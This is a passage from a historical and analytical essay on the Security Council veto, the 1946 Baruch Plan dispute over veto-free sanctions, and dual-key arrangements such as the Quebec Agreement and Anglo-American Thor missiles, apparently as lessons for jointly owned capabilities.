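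That defence has some force, because a state that waives its veto by treaty has consented in advance to a whole class of decisions. But it consents without knowing who will accuse it or on what evidence, and American officials had refused to give that kind of advance consent for the use of their own troops in 1945.

The memorandum also appealed to Article 51 of the Charter, which preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defense if an armed attack occurs". A country under atomic attack could respond without waiting for the Council, but by then it might have lost several cities. The Americans therefore suggested that the treaty could define "armed attack" more broadly, to include some of the steps leading up to one.

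Self-defence is a decision rule that lets one state act alone. A broad definition of attack would have allowed a government to bomb a foreign laboratory based on its own intelligence. This would have bypassed the veto, but it would also have led to many more attacks prompted by false alarms.

By November, Baruch's staff were looking to Article 51 of the UN Charter as a way out of the dispute, Acheson said in a private talk. Ross, an adviser to the American delegation, recorded the talk in *Memorandum of Conversation*. The staff hoped to find in the article an obligation of self-defence as well as a right. Acheson did not think the idea very important.

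### Gromyko's case

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied to Baruch on 19 June 1946 with a draft treaty. It would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require governments to destroy their stocks within three months. Within six months, each government would pass laws severely punishing violations.

In July Gromyko went further, asserting that the states in which violations occurred should punish them, according to the sociologist Edward Shils in *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission*. Acheson objected in his talk with Ross that countries could control opium because the violators were individuals, whereas atomic violators would be states, which could hardly be expected to police themselves.

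Gromyko had a much stronger argument about the Charter, which he made most fully in a speech on 14 February 1947 (UN Security Council, *Security Council Official Records*, 1947). He agreed that the Council must punish violators, by sanctions if necessary. The only question, he argued, was whether it would follow the Charter or violate it in doing so. He regarded the unanimity of the five permanent members as the foundation of the Council's work and of the United Nations itself. Abandoning unanimity on atomic matters, in his view, would mean assuming that the great powers were the most likely violators, which would sow suspicion among the states whose cooperation was necessary for peace.

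The sponsors of the Charter, including the United States, had said much the same at San Francisco when they defended the veto, so Gromyko was holding the Americans to a bargain they had helped write. His argument was weakest, and Baruch's strongest, on whether a veto could prevent punishment. Gromyko called that fear "absolutely groundless" and suggested that only naive people could believe it, but he did not explain how the Council would punish a permanent member that voted against its own punishment.

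The Soviet Union also had reason to fear the votes of the other members. The UN Security Council record lists eleven states present that day: the five permanent members, Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Syria. The Soviet Union could normally rely on Poland. If any seven votes had been enough for sanctions, the United States, Britain, France and China would have needed three of the remaining five states to impose them, and the Soviet Union and Poland would have needed three to block them.

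The United States was offering to give up the same legal right but would have lost much less, because it could have blocked a decision with the support of four friendly states, and it had more than four. Shils wrote that the veto was a "great comfort and reassurance" to the Soviets against a usually hostile majority. Within ten days of Baruch's speech, the Soviet newspaper Pravda declared that Russia would never surrender the veto and called the plan an American bid for "world rule", according to a summary of the front page of The Charlotte News (1946).

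Baruch's list of offences made this fear more reasonable. It included "willful interference" with the authority's work, which was less clear-cut than possessing a bomb and might cover a quarrel over an inspector's travel permit. A majority that disliked the Soviet government could have treated such a quarrel as an international crime. The Americans never showed how the treaty would prevent that.

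### How far Moscow moved

In October 1946 the two sides still disagreed about whether to have an international control body. Other delegates asked whether such a body would conduct a proposed survey of the world's uranium and thorium. According to Shils, Gromyko replied after some delay that his delegation considered national control "to be sufficient".

A few days later Stalin said in an interview that "a strong international control is needed". His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, repeated the point in a speech to the General Assembly on 29 October. Soviet documents show that the two men prepared this change together. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* summarises a cable of 27 October in which Molotov told Stalin what he planned to say about the veto, atomic bombs and arms reductions. On 7 November, after seeing the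 American reaction, Molotov proposed adding to the Soviet plan an institution for international control, which the Security Council would create.

Molotov also told the Assembly that the veto need not apply to the control body's daily work. Gromyko repeated this at the Commission's meeting of 30 December. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946), in the New York Herald Tribune, quoted him as saying that the control and inspection bodies should have their own rules, allowing decisions "by majority in appropriate cases".

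This was a considerable concession, since it let a majority send inspectors to a Soviet plant over Soviet objections, at least in some cases. The dispute over voting rules was now about punishment. The Americans could have asked Gromyko which cases he considered appropriate, and in particular whether a majority could formally declare that a state had broken the treaty. That would have moved the discussion from the veto to the powers of the control body, a much less sensitive subject. Instead, they held to their original proposal.

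Warren Austin, the American delegate on the Security Council, noticed how much the disagreement had narrowed. Replying to Gromyko in February 1947, he welcomed the agreement that violators must be punished and said that the remaining question seemed to be a legal one. According to the UN Security Council record, he asked whether the Charter permitted effective safeguards "without depending solely on the Security Council for enforcement". If it did, the Soviet Union could keep its veto in the Council and the other states could act outside it. It is hard to see why Moscow would have preferred that arrangement. Moments later, Austin conceded that the legal question was "largely based on a question of policy".

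### The vote of 30 December 1946

Baruch submitted his formal recommendations on 5 December and pressed for a vote before the end of the year, when the Commission's membership would change. Eleven days later, Gromyko sent the text to the foreign ministry in Moscow (*Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, 1946). In the text he sent, the permanent members would agree not to use their vetoes to protect a violator from the consequences of its actions.

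Under this wording, governments would promise how to vote, but the Charter would not change, so a permanent member could still have defeated sanctions by voting against them. The wording also does not specify who would decide whether such a vote was protecting a violator, and a government might sincerely doubt that any violation had taken place.

The text that Gromyko sent also said that the control system would come into force only when the states whose participation was necessary for its success had signed and ratified the treaty. The Soviet Union was plainly one of those states. It could block any limit on its veto by refusing to ratify the treaty, so the most that Baruch could win in the Commission was a recommendation.

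Even Baruch's supporters had doubts about the no-veto clause. Delegates had been calling it "unrealistic" in private since June, according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*. In November Acheson doubted that Baruch had the ten votes he was counting on, and told Ross he had definite information that the British disagreed with Baruch. Quo, the Chinese delegate, said he would vote for Baruch's resolutions in principle but that a unanimous decision might be desirable.

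Baruch tried to meet these doubts by removing the veto only for violations that the treaty could define in advance. The Council would deal with unforeseen ones under its usual rule. This makes some sense, since governments can agree beforehand only on penalties for acts they can describe. But the acts easiest to describe, such as seizing a plant, are also the gravest, and the Soviet Union would still have lost its veto over those. Shils reports that the distinction did not impress the French or the Canadians either.

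According to Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles*, Gromyko asked for time to think the proposals over, but Baruch insisted that he agree within three days. On 17 December Gromyko stopped taking part in the discussions, saying he needed more time to study the text.

He returned for the final meeting. *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946), a cable sent that evening, lists his main objections: the draft report did not place atomic control specifically within the Security Council system, its veto proposals amounted to a revision of the Charter, and a ban on atomic weapons should have come first. He asked the Commission to go through the American proposals item by item. The Australians thought this would throw away six months of work.

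The Commission adopted the report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands voted with the United States. The Polish delegate, Oscar Lange, said that some passages lacked the necessary agreement among the five great powers, but that the Commission had done "great work" on the basic issues.

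The delegates voted on an entire report of 85 pages, so nobody knows how many of the ten would have supported the veto clauses on their own. Kihss records that the Dutch delegate suggested a separate vote on those clauses and then let the idea drop. That same day the British delegate, Sir Alexander Cadogan, said he had hoped that different wording might win unanimous acceptance, though he also regretted that the Soviet Union rejected even the principle.

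### The postponement of 1947

Baruch resigned soon afterwards. Time reported that he told Truman his task was fulfilled, although the Security Council had yet to face the veto question.

On 18 February 1947 Gromyko proposed twelve amendments to the Commission's report. One deleted the veto clause, as expected. Another called for an international body to inspect, supervise and manage existing plants, which went well beyond anything he had accepted before. Shils writes that for nearly two weeks agreement seemed to be getting closer. On 5 March, however, Gromyko attacked international management as "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", presumably on new instructions from Moscow, and ten days later he revised his amendment.

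The Soviet Union presented its own full plan on 11 June. It provided for periodic inspections, but normally only of plants that governments had declared. On 23 July the Commission postponed the veto question indefinitely. According to The Press' *Atomic Energy Control* (1947), the delegates had by then agreed that the veto should not apply to the control agency's daily operations. The Soviets still wanted the Security Council to decide on punishment under its ordinary voting rule. The Commission stopped work in the spring of 1948 without an agreement.

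### Did the veto clause sink the plan?

Some evidence suggests that the dispute over the veto hindered agreement. Kihss described the veto over punishments as the only major point on which the Commission had divided. Shils thought there had been a reasonable basis for compromise in the first weeks, when the Americans might have dropped the more offensive parts of the veto clause in return for Soviet acceptance of the main control structure. The French, Dutch and Australian delegates tried to move the talks on to technical subjects, but the third American memorandum made the veto central again.

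In 1947, after setting the veto aside, the delegates still could not agree. In August a committee of the Commission listed five differences between the majority's plan and the Soviet one: the veto, the safeguards themselves, the number of treaties, the order in which the stages of control would begin, and whether the international body could do research on atomic weapons. Shils adds a sixth, the destruction of existing bombs, which the Soviets had demanded from the start without ever specifying whether they meant detonating the bombs or taking them apart.

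This is an imperfect test, because the Americans had only postponed their demand, and relations between the two countries had become much worse since the previous summer. The Soviet Union might have responded better to an earlier concession. But on 24 July 1946 Gromyko had said that his government could not accept the American proposals in their present form "either as a whole or in separate parts", which suggests that he was not looking for a trade over a single clause.

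Without the clause, the authority could still have owned mines, run reactors and sent out inspectors under its own majority rule, and the world would have had warning of a seizure. The authority would have lacked a lawful way to order sanctions against a great power, but Acheson and Lilienthal had been prepared to accept that. Some people at the time thought the clause was essential, and The Spectator (1946) went too far in arguing that the Lilienthal plan "cannot be applied" if any great power clung to the veto.

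### A convenient reason to refuse

A second explanation is that the clause gave Moscow a respectable reason for rejecting a plan it would have rejected anyway. The Soviet government could say it was defending the Charter instead of admitting that it did not want foreigners managing its factories. Shils notes that the Soviets regarded the "iron curtain" against foreign observers as one of their most strategic defences. The plan would have breached that defence by admitting large numbers of international inspectors and managers.

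The Soviet archives support this explanation up to a point. The University of Maryland Digital Archive concludes from the cables that Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations carefully, though they did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable. They also had an alternative in their own bomb project, which they had sped up in response to the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Every month without a treaty brought them closer to a bomb, and they tested one in August 1949.

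The United States also benefited from delay, because without an agreement it remained the only country with atomic weapons and could go on making them. Gromyko complained that the Americans were using this production to exert political pressure. Truman had written to Baruch in July 1946 that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm against it.

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of what these years can teach about governing new technologies, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) judge that several causes were each enough to make the talks fail. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world and very different expectations of the talks, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe also find that the American administration had given up whatever hope it had by the middle of 1946, about the time Baruch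 made his speech. If that is right, neither government much expected the talks to succeed, and a quarrel over the veto suited both.

This explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that the clause alone defeated the plan. Still, nobody has found a document showing that Stalin had decided to refuse whatever the Americans offered. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians have done relatively little work on the Soviet side. Shils saw more confusion than calculation there. He described Soviet delegates who arrived almost unprepared, contradicted themselves and waited for instructions that sometimes did not come. In August 1947 Gromyko suddenly asked the Commission to discuss the points on which the two plans agreed, but the majority, exasperated by then, ignored him. Shils thought the majority should have accepted, even though the discussion would probably have achieved nothing.

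### "Paper talk"

Acheson thought the argument about the veto was beside the point. He told Ross in November 1946 that Baruch had led the country into "an insoluble problem". In his view, the automatic sanction against violators that people kept insisting on did not exist, because no marshal or sheriff could enforce the law against a state.

Acheson then asked who the violator would be. Everyone in the United States was thinking of the Soviet Union. He expected that if it broke the treaty, the world would divide almost at once into two blocs of roughly equal power and go to war. The same thing could happen without a treaty. He called the discussion of enforcement "paper talk" and said that what mattered was whether governments would act when the time came.

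General Andrew McNaughton, the Canadian delegate, said much the same to the Commission. He argued that if the other states felt they had to apply military sanctions to a great power, they would have to overcome its resistance by force, whether or not it had cast a veto. "The use of force against a great power means war", he said, as quoted by Shils. He urged the delegates to word their report carefully. Time argued more simply that a nation immoral enough to commit a major violation would probably refuse its punishment too, "whatever its treaty commitments".

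The same reasoning applies to the promise in Baruch's text of 5 December. A government that had broken its promise not to build bombs would probably not have kept its promise not to use its veto, so the clause would have failed in the case for which the Americans had designed it.

But a voting rule can matter even when it cannot stop a determined great power. If seven members could authorise sanctions against the Soviet Union, its enemies could attack it in the name of the United Nations, and governments that would stay out of an unlawful war might join a lawful one. Soviet leaders had reason to care about this, especially if they expected false or exaggerated accusations. Acheson still wanted a treaty if it would help "a little", and he thought the United States obviously had to set up some system of enforcement, as long as it did not rely on that system too heavily.

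His argument also covers only one kind of violator. He set the small powers aside because nobody in Washington was worried about them in 1946. But the ruler of Ruritania might be an ally of a permanent member. Under the Charter, that member can prevent a lawful blockade by voting against it, with almost no consequences for itself. If it had signed Baruch's promise, it would have to break a treaty in public to cast the same vote. If the treaty had removed the veto altogether, its vote could not stop the blockade, and it would have to decide whether to send its own ships to defend Ruritania's reactor.

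## The Security Council veto in practice

The five permanent members of the Security Council kept the veto that Baruch had wanted to limit, and by the end of November 2026 they had used it 323 times. Those votes provide eighty years of evidence about how a veto works in practice, although the Council, unlike a joint owner, owns almost none of the forces it sends.

### What counts as a veto

A permanent member that dislikes a draft but does not want to block it can abstain. Russia and China did this on 11 March 2026, during the war that began with American and Israeli attacks on Iran. The Council voted 13 to 0 to condemn Iran's strikes on its Gulf neighbours (Lederer and Amiri, 2026, *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution*).

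A permanent member's vote against a draft counts as a veto only if the draft would otherwise have enough votes to pass, according to the UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015). On 30 October 2026 the Council voted on two rival drafts about Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony that Morocco annexed in 1975. Russia vetoed the American draft. The Russian draft then got only three of the nine votes it needed, so the United States did not need to veto it.

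The veto does not apply to procedural questions. Anadolu Agency reports that in September 2026 Russia objected to holding a meeting on Iran, telling the Council that it had finished with the subject. The meeting went ahead, and Russia had to veto the draft resolution instead.

A permanent member can try to get around this exemption with a "double veto", first on whether a question is procedural and then on the question itself. But the Council's president can rule that the question is procedural. In 1959 the Soviet Union tried to use a double veto to stop the Council from sending a fact-finding committee to Laos. The president ruled that the question was procedural, and the committee went to Laos.

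### The record by country

The table below adds the votes of September and October 2026 to the totals in *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), which ends on 7 April. It leaves out two vetoes from private meetings on the choice of a Secretary-General, because the official records do not name the states that cast them.

| Permanent member | All vetoes | Against new UN members | Since 1990 |
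|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, including the Soviet Union | 158 | 51 | 44 |
| United States | 94 | 7 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 23 | 2 | 20 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 323 | 60 | 91 |

Because several members sometimes veto the same proposal, these vetoes blocked only 267 proposals. According to the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *United Nations Security Council voting data* (2026), the Council had adopted 2,815 resolutions by the end of January 2026, more than ten for every proposal blocked.

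The main user of the veto has changed with the balance of votes. *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the non-profit organisation Security Council Report, follows the legal scholar Michael Scharf in dividing the Cold War into two periods. Until 1965 most UN members leaned towards the West, and the Soviet Union vetoed often while the United States never did. After that, decolonisation brought in many new members, and the United States became the heavier user. It cast its first veto in March 1970 and has since cast more than any other member, most often to protect Israel. The United States had been ready to limit the veto in 1946, when the Soviet Union needed it against a hostile majority, but later came to need it for the same reason.

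Britain and France used many of their vetoes in the 1970s and 1980s to limit measures against white-ruled governments in southern Africa. Both last used the veto in December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a resolution condemning the US invasion of Panama.

The 1990s had the fewest vetoed drafts of any decade, with ten. From 2015 to 2024 there were 37, more than in the previous 25 years combined. Russia has vetoed eighteen drafts on Syria since 2011, ten of them with China. China has cast eighteen vetoes since 2007, all jointly with Russia.

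### What the count leaves out

States sometimes drop a proposal before anyone can veto it. In spring 2026 Iran was blocking the Strait of Hormuz, through which a fifth of the world's oil normally passes. Bahrain drafted a resolution allowing states to reopen it by "all necessary means", a UN phrase that includes force. Russia, China and France objected. Bahrain changed the phrase to "all defensive means necessary", and then removed the Council's authorisation. The last version only encouraged states to coordinate defensive efforts, such as escorting merchant ships. Russia and China still vetoed it on 7 April. Lederer and Amiri doubted that the resolution, by then, could have affected the war.

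The count of one blocked draft and two vetoes leaves out that the Gulf states had already lost the authorisation they wanted, and that France had helped to remove it without casting a negative vote.

Diplomats call it a "pocket veto" when the threat of a veto keeps a draft from reaching a vote. Pocket vetoes are hard to document because sponsors usually circulate a draft officially only when they expect it to pass. In a well-known case from March 2003, the United States, Britain and Spain abandoned a draft on Iraq after France had promised to vote against it, but it is unclear whether they had the nine votes they needed anyway. In April 1994, two weeks into the genocide in Rwanda, the Council voted unanimously to cut its force there to 270 people. *Living with the Veto* includes Rwanda among the places where the threat of a veto prevented meaningful action, but no change in the voting rule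 would have produced troops that governments did not want to send.

The count can also exaggerate the veto's effect. Sixty vetoes only kept a state out of the UN, in many cases temporarily. Russia told the General Assembly in 2022 that vetoes often result from "a tactical struggle in the Council" in which sponsors want to make an opponent look bad. That explanation serves Russia's interests, but it is partly right, since a sponsor can put a draft it knows will fail to the vote for publicity. The rise in vetoes since 2015 may therefore reflect both more obstruction and more drafts that nobody expected to pass.

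### Monitors and missions that ended

A veto's effects are easiest to measure when the Council must vote to keep something running. UN missions and expert panels usually have fixed-term mandates, and they close if the Council does not renew them.

The mission in Western Sahara had monitored a ceasefire since 1991. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) describes two competing drafts on its future. The American draft would have endorsed Moroccan sovereignty and kept the mission until April 2027, then replaced it with a political mission. The Russian draft would have renewed the mission for a year. Both drafts failed, and the mandate expired the next day. Neither sponsor had proposed this immediate end, since either draft would have given the mission at least six more months.

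The veto of September 2026 ended the work of the experts who monitored the sanctions on Iran. The sanctions still freeze Iranian assets abroad and prohibit arms deals, as Lederer (2026) notes in *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*. Russia had ended the panel on North Korea the same way in March 2024. In both cases the sanctions had no end date, but the panel had to be renewed. Russia could not have lifted the sanctions, because the United States would have vetoed that, but it could stop the UN from reporting who was breaking them. Russia maintains that the Iranian sanctions lapsed in October 2025, which would make the panel unlawful.

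Syria's losses were far greater, but it is harder to say how many of them the vetoes caused. By August 2015 the war had killed more than 250,000 people, and Russia and China had vetoed four drafts. None of the four would have sent troops, and nobody can know whether the Syrian government would have yielded to condemnation or the threat of sanctions. The vetoes had a clearer effect on inspection. In October and November 2017 Russia vetoed several attempts to renew a team that identified who had used chemical weapons in Syria, so the team closed. The following June the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, where no state has a veto, voted 82 to 24 to give the task to the organisation's own inspectors.

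### The case for the veto

The best argument for the veto is that it helps prevent war between great powers. If nine members could order force against Russia or the United States, other states would have to fight a nuclear power or admit that they would not enforce the order. The veto blocks such an order before they face that choice. It also gives the strongest states a reason to stay in the organisation, where they can still negotiate.

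The history of the League of Nations supports this. Japan left in 1933 after the League's Assembly voted 42 to 1 to condemn its seizure of Manchuria. Japan cast the only vote against, which did not count because it was a party to the dispute. Germany left the same year and Italy in 1937, and in 1939 the League expelled the Soviet Union for attacking Finland. No permanent member has left the UN, and none can be expelled against its will, because expulsion requires a Security Council recommendation, which the member could veto. But the comparison can't isolate the veto's effect, since nuclear weapons have also given these states strong reasons to avoid war and keep talking.

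The Korean War is the nearest thing to a test of how the Council would act without a Soviet veto. In January 1950 the Soviet delegate, Yakov Malik, began a boycott of the Council because the Chinese Nationalists, by then confined to Taiwan, still held China's seat. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June. Two days later the Council recommended that UN members help the South, with exactly the seven votes it then needed. In July it asked them to put their troops under American command, and fifteen countries besides the United States eventually sent troops. The Soviet Union called these decisions illegal because the Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members and an absent member has not concurred, but the Council treated absence like abstention, which it did not count as a veto. Malik returned in August and vetoed an American draft resolution on Korea in September.

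If the Soviet Union had not been boycotting the Security Council, it would surely have vetoed the call to help South Korea. South Korea survived, which supports the view that the veto usually protects aggressors. However, in October the UN force crossed into the North with the General Assembly's encouragement, and China entered the war. The veto was meant to keep the UN out of wars between great powers, but soldiers under the UN flag were soon fighting China's army, while Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones.

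Yet a Soviet veto would probably not have kept the United States out. President Truman had ordered air and naval support for South Korea before the Council's vote of 27 June. A veto would have deprived him of the UN's endorsement and perhaps of some allies. Korea therefore suggests that the veto rule is more reliable at keeping the UN out of a war than at preventing one.

The defence also covers fewer vetoes than its supporters sometimes imply. In the terms of the five-owner example, a wrongful war against a nuclear power would do so much harm that R is enormous and unanimity is easy to justify. A veto that closes a panel of experts does not prevent such a war. Global Policy Forum's *Changing Patterns in the Use of the Veto in the Security Council* found that only a minority of vetoes concerned vital questions of international security. Even the drafts on Ukraine that Russia vetoed in 2022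 would have condemned its conduct without authorising force against it.

Defenders of the veto can reply that mild resolutions lead to stronger ones, as the sponsors of the Charter warned in 1945. For example, Russia and China abstained in March 2011 when the Council authorised the protection of civilians in Libya, and then complained that NATO had used the mandate to bring down the government. That October they vetoed the first draft resolution on Syria. A permanent member has little control over how others use a mandate once it passes, so a cautious member may veto early.

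### Taking the matter to the General Assembly

No state has a veto in the General Assembly, which adopted the "Uniting for Peace" resolution in November 1950 by 52 votes to 5. Under the resolution, the Assembly can recommend measures, including armed force, if disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting against a threat to peace. Any nine Council members can now refer a matter to the Assembly, and no permanent member can block the referral because the vote is procedural. A majority of the Assembly's members can also call an emergency session. The Assembly's recommendations need a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, and are not binding.

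The procedure worked best against Britain and France in 1956. They had joined Israel in attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal and vetoed calls for a ceasefire. Seven Council members voted to summon the Assembly, and Britain and France voted against. The Assembly called for a ceasefire and created the first armed UN peacekeeping force, and the British and French withdrew within two months. American financial pressure on Britain probably mattered more than the Assembly's votes.

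*Living with the Veto* counts eight referrals by the Council under Uniting for Peace and five uses of it by the Assembly on its own initiative. The Assembly has recommended force only once, for Korea in February 1951, and lawyers still disagree about whether it was just endorsing what the Council had already decided. After Russia vetoed a draft on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Assembly condemned the invasion, but Russian troops stayed. The Assembly has had more success with tasks that don't require troops. It recommended a register of war damage in Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023. In 2016, without using Uniting for Peace, it created a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria.

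In April 2022 the Assembly adopted a further rule by consensus, after a campaign led by Liechtenstein. Whenever a permanent member casts a veto, the Assembly must meet within ten working days to debate it, unless an emergency session on the same situation is already under way. The vetoing state does not have to explain itself, but through 2025 every state that cast a veto chose to speak.

Permanent members vetoed 15 drafts and amendments in the 55 months before the rule and 23 in the 55 months after it. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza gave them more occasions to use the veto, so the rule may still have discouraged a few vetoes, but nothing in the record shows that it did. The United States co-sponsored the rule and then vetoed eight proposals between October 2023 and September 2025. *Living with the Veto* concludes that the rule "has not curtailed the use of the veto".

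One reason may be that governments are often willing to defend their vetoes in public. The Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Assembly in April 2026 that resolutions must not lend "a veneer of legitimacy" to unauthorised military operations, and that China's vote on Hormuz would "stand the test of history" (United Nations, *UN / STRAIT OF HORMUZ VETO*). The debates do clarify what votes meant. *La Asamblea General de la ONU deja al descubierto las diferencias* (García, 2026) reports that Latvia used the Western Sahara debate to explain that its vote for the American draft had not recognised Moroccan sovereignty. But the Assembly took no new decision on the territory's status that day, even though *Beyond the Veto* (Gaston, 2026) finds precedents for three ways it could respond to the end of the mission. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said during the debate on Iran that the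 procedure "cannot substitute" for effective action by the Council (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026).

### Promises of restraint

Other proposals ask permanent members not to use the veto during mass atrocities. In 2001 a commission set up by Canada suggested that they not block military action to protect civilians if a majority supported it, unless their own vital interests were involved. This exception would have let each member decide when the commitment applied.

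Two pledges from 2015 leave out that exception. France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members jointly give up the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and 107 states now support the idea. A separate code of conduct, which 130 UN members have joined, commits any of them on the Council not to vote against a "credible" draft to prevent or end such crimes. Britain insisted on the word "credible", possibly to guard against drafts with a hidden political purpose, but a government can also use the word to reject a draft as not credible.

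France is the only permanent member behind the first pledge, and only France and Britain have joined the second. Neither had cast a veto since 1989, so the pledges cover only the two permanent members that had already stopped using it. France has suggested that the Secretary-General could identify the cases that qualify, perhaps at the request of fifty states. Someone other than the voter would then decide when a pledge applied, which Baruch's promise of December 1946 did not provide for. Russia, China and the United States would still have to accept this arrangement.

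The Charter already limits the veto by requiring parties to a dispute to abstain on decisions about its peaceful settlement, but states have hardly ever obeyed this rule since 1960. *Living with the Veto* reports eight cases of compliance from 1946 to 1951, and sixteen failures to comply between 1952 and 1990. The Charter does not define a party to a dispute, and the other permanent members may prefer not to object. When Russia vetoed a draft resolution on its planned referendum in Crimea in 2014, no Council member invoked the duty to abstain, perhaps because each of the other four permanent members might want to vote in a dispute of its own one day.

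### Acting without the Council

States with their own forces can also ignore the Council. In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over its treatment of the Albanians of Kosovo. NATO had not sought the Council's authorisation because it expected Russia, and possibly China, to veto it. Russia then proposed a resolution demanding an end to the bombing and lost by 12 votes to 3. Even if the resolution had won the nine votes it needed, the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed it. In June, after Yugoslavia gave way, the Council approved an international force for Kosovo.

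The veto therefore kept the Council from authorizing NATO to act and also from ordering it to stop. In practice, a permanent member with its own aircraft needs only its own vote to start a war. The American and Israeli attacks on Iran in 2026 also had no Council mandate, and on the day of the Hormuz veto President Trump was threatening to bomb Iranian power plants and bridges whatever the Council did.

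Bypassing the veto reduces the harm from wrongful inaction when the states acting alone are right, but it also brings back the danger that the most optimistic government decides for everyone. Whether the Kosovo intervention was a justified rescue or a bad precedent is still disputed, and it may have been both.

### Borrowed forces and owned ones

The Charter's drafters expected members to place troops at the Council's disposal under standing agreements, but no state ever signed one. When the Council authorises force, each government still decides whether to send its own soldiers. The intervention in Korea needed seven votes in the Council, and then sixteen governments each decided to send forces. In Bosnia in the 1990s, UN officials and NATO each had to approve air strikes even after the Council had authorised them.

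A body that owned its missiles would lack this second check, because once its members voted to fire, its staff could do so without asking any parliament for troops. A mistaken or captured majority would therefore be more dangerous there than in the Council, which is a reason for a higher quota than the Council's record alone would suggest. But a veto could also do more harm. NATO could bomb Yugoslavia without the Council's authorisation because its members had their own aircraft, whereas states that had handed their only missile defences to a joint authority would have none to use if one owner blocked a launch.

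The record cannot show which of these effects is larger. Historians cannot count the wars that were avoided, and the vetoed drafts are an unusual sample, because they include some written to fail and exclude many that sponsors abandoned. The Council's panels and missions are a closer comparison for jointly owned capabilities than wars are, because the Council creates them and its vote directly decides whether they continue. If a joint missile shield needed yearly renewal under the Council's rule, any permanent member could switch it off by vetoing the renewal. The shield could also lapse when every owner wanted to keep it, if they split over two rival drafts and neither passed.

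## Arrangements in which each owner holds a key

Two owners of a weapon can promise not to use it without each other's consent, or they can build it so that it works only if both take part. Both arrangements have a quota of two out of two and give each owner a veto, but only the second prevents an owner from breaking the agreement and using the weapon alone.

### A promise about the atomic bomb

In August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to develop the atomic bomb together. Under the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), the two countries would never use it against each other, and neither would use it against anyone else "without each other's consent". A Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian, would supervise the project and settle questions about what the agreement meant. The text sets no penalty for breaking either promise.

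On 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Wilson, a British member of the Combined Policy Committee, told London that the Americans would soon need an answer about using the bomb against Japan. Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, describes a short discussion of the wording, after which Churchill initialled the British consent on 1 July. The US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) show that Wilson conveyed it in a single sentence on 4 July. The consent covered Hiroshima, Nagasaki and any other Japanese target the Americans might choose.

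Historians disagree about why Britain agreed so easily. The official British historians thought the government knew its opinion hardly mattered and hoped that being agreeable would prolong atomic cooperation after the war. Others argue that Churchill wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. Hymans objects that both explanations treat Britain as a single decision-maker. Churchill refused to inform most of his ministers or the chiefs of staff, and wrote "What can they do about it?" beside one request to tell more people. Three of the few who did know had doubts about using the bomb without diplomatic preparation. One of them, the ambassador Lord Halifax, went to the American Secretary of War on his own initiative to suggest giving Japan 48 hours' warning.

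One man therefore held the British key, and he did not want advice on whether to turn it. The calculations with five owners assumed that each one studies the evidence before voting, but an owner's signature adds no evidence if it is given to please a partner.

If Britain had refused, it could only have protested or stopped cooperating on research and uranium, because the Americans had the bombs, the aircraft and the factories.

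The clause did not last long once American politicians learned of it. *Memorandum of Conversation* (Forrestal, 1947) records that two senators raised it with Robert Lovett, the Under Secretary of State. Lovett explained that the British had wanted the clause partly because they feared reprisals against their own country if the United States used the bomb in Europe. He wanted to scrap it and to move most of Britain's 3,250 tons of uranium across the Atlantic. One of the senators, Arthur Vandenberg, said he would propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if Lovett failed.

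Lovett succeeded. In January 1948 the three governments agreed that the promise that gave Britain a veto would have "no further force or effect", according to a later US State Department record. Lovett (1948) told Congress in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State* that the British negotiators had arrived with orders not to give up a pound of uranium. They nevertheless agreed to let their stockpile shrink to a small fraction of its size, so Britain lost its veto and much of its bargaining power in the same deal. The promise had held during the war, but Britain had never tested it by refusing consent.

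### Two keys in one missile

Ten years later Britain got a veto that did not depend on American good faith. Under an agreement of February 1958, the United States supplied sixty Thor missiles, which were based in eastern England and the Midlands and could reach the western Soviet Union. Each carried a warhead about a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The agreement required the two governments to decide jointly on any launch. During the negotiations the British had asked for a clause that would "at least appear to give the UK some physical control".

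*The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) explains that launch orders travelled down two separate chains of command, one American and one British. At the end of a fifteen-minute countdown, a British officer turned a key to start the launch and an American officer turned another to arm the warhead. Either government could refuse by telling its officer not to turn the key.

The lock had faults. In 1960 a British officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers had to fix the fault in every Thor. Another officer recalled that finding ways around the two keys was "a game we all played", apparently to improve the system. The two vetoes were also unequal, because British crews ran the missiles and only one American took part in each launch. Twigge and Scott think the British could perhaps have armed a missile without American permission,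 but that it was almost inconceivable for one American to have launched it against the will of a British crew.

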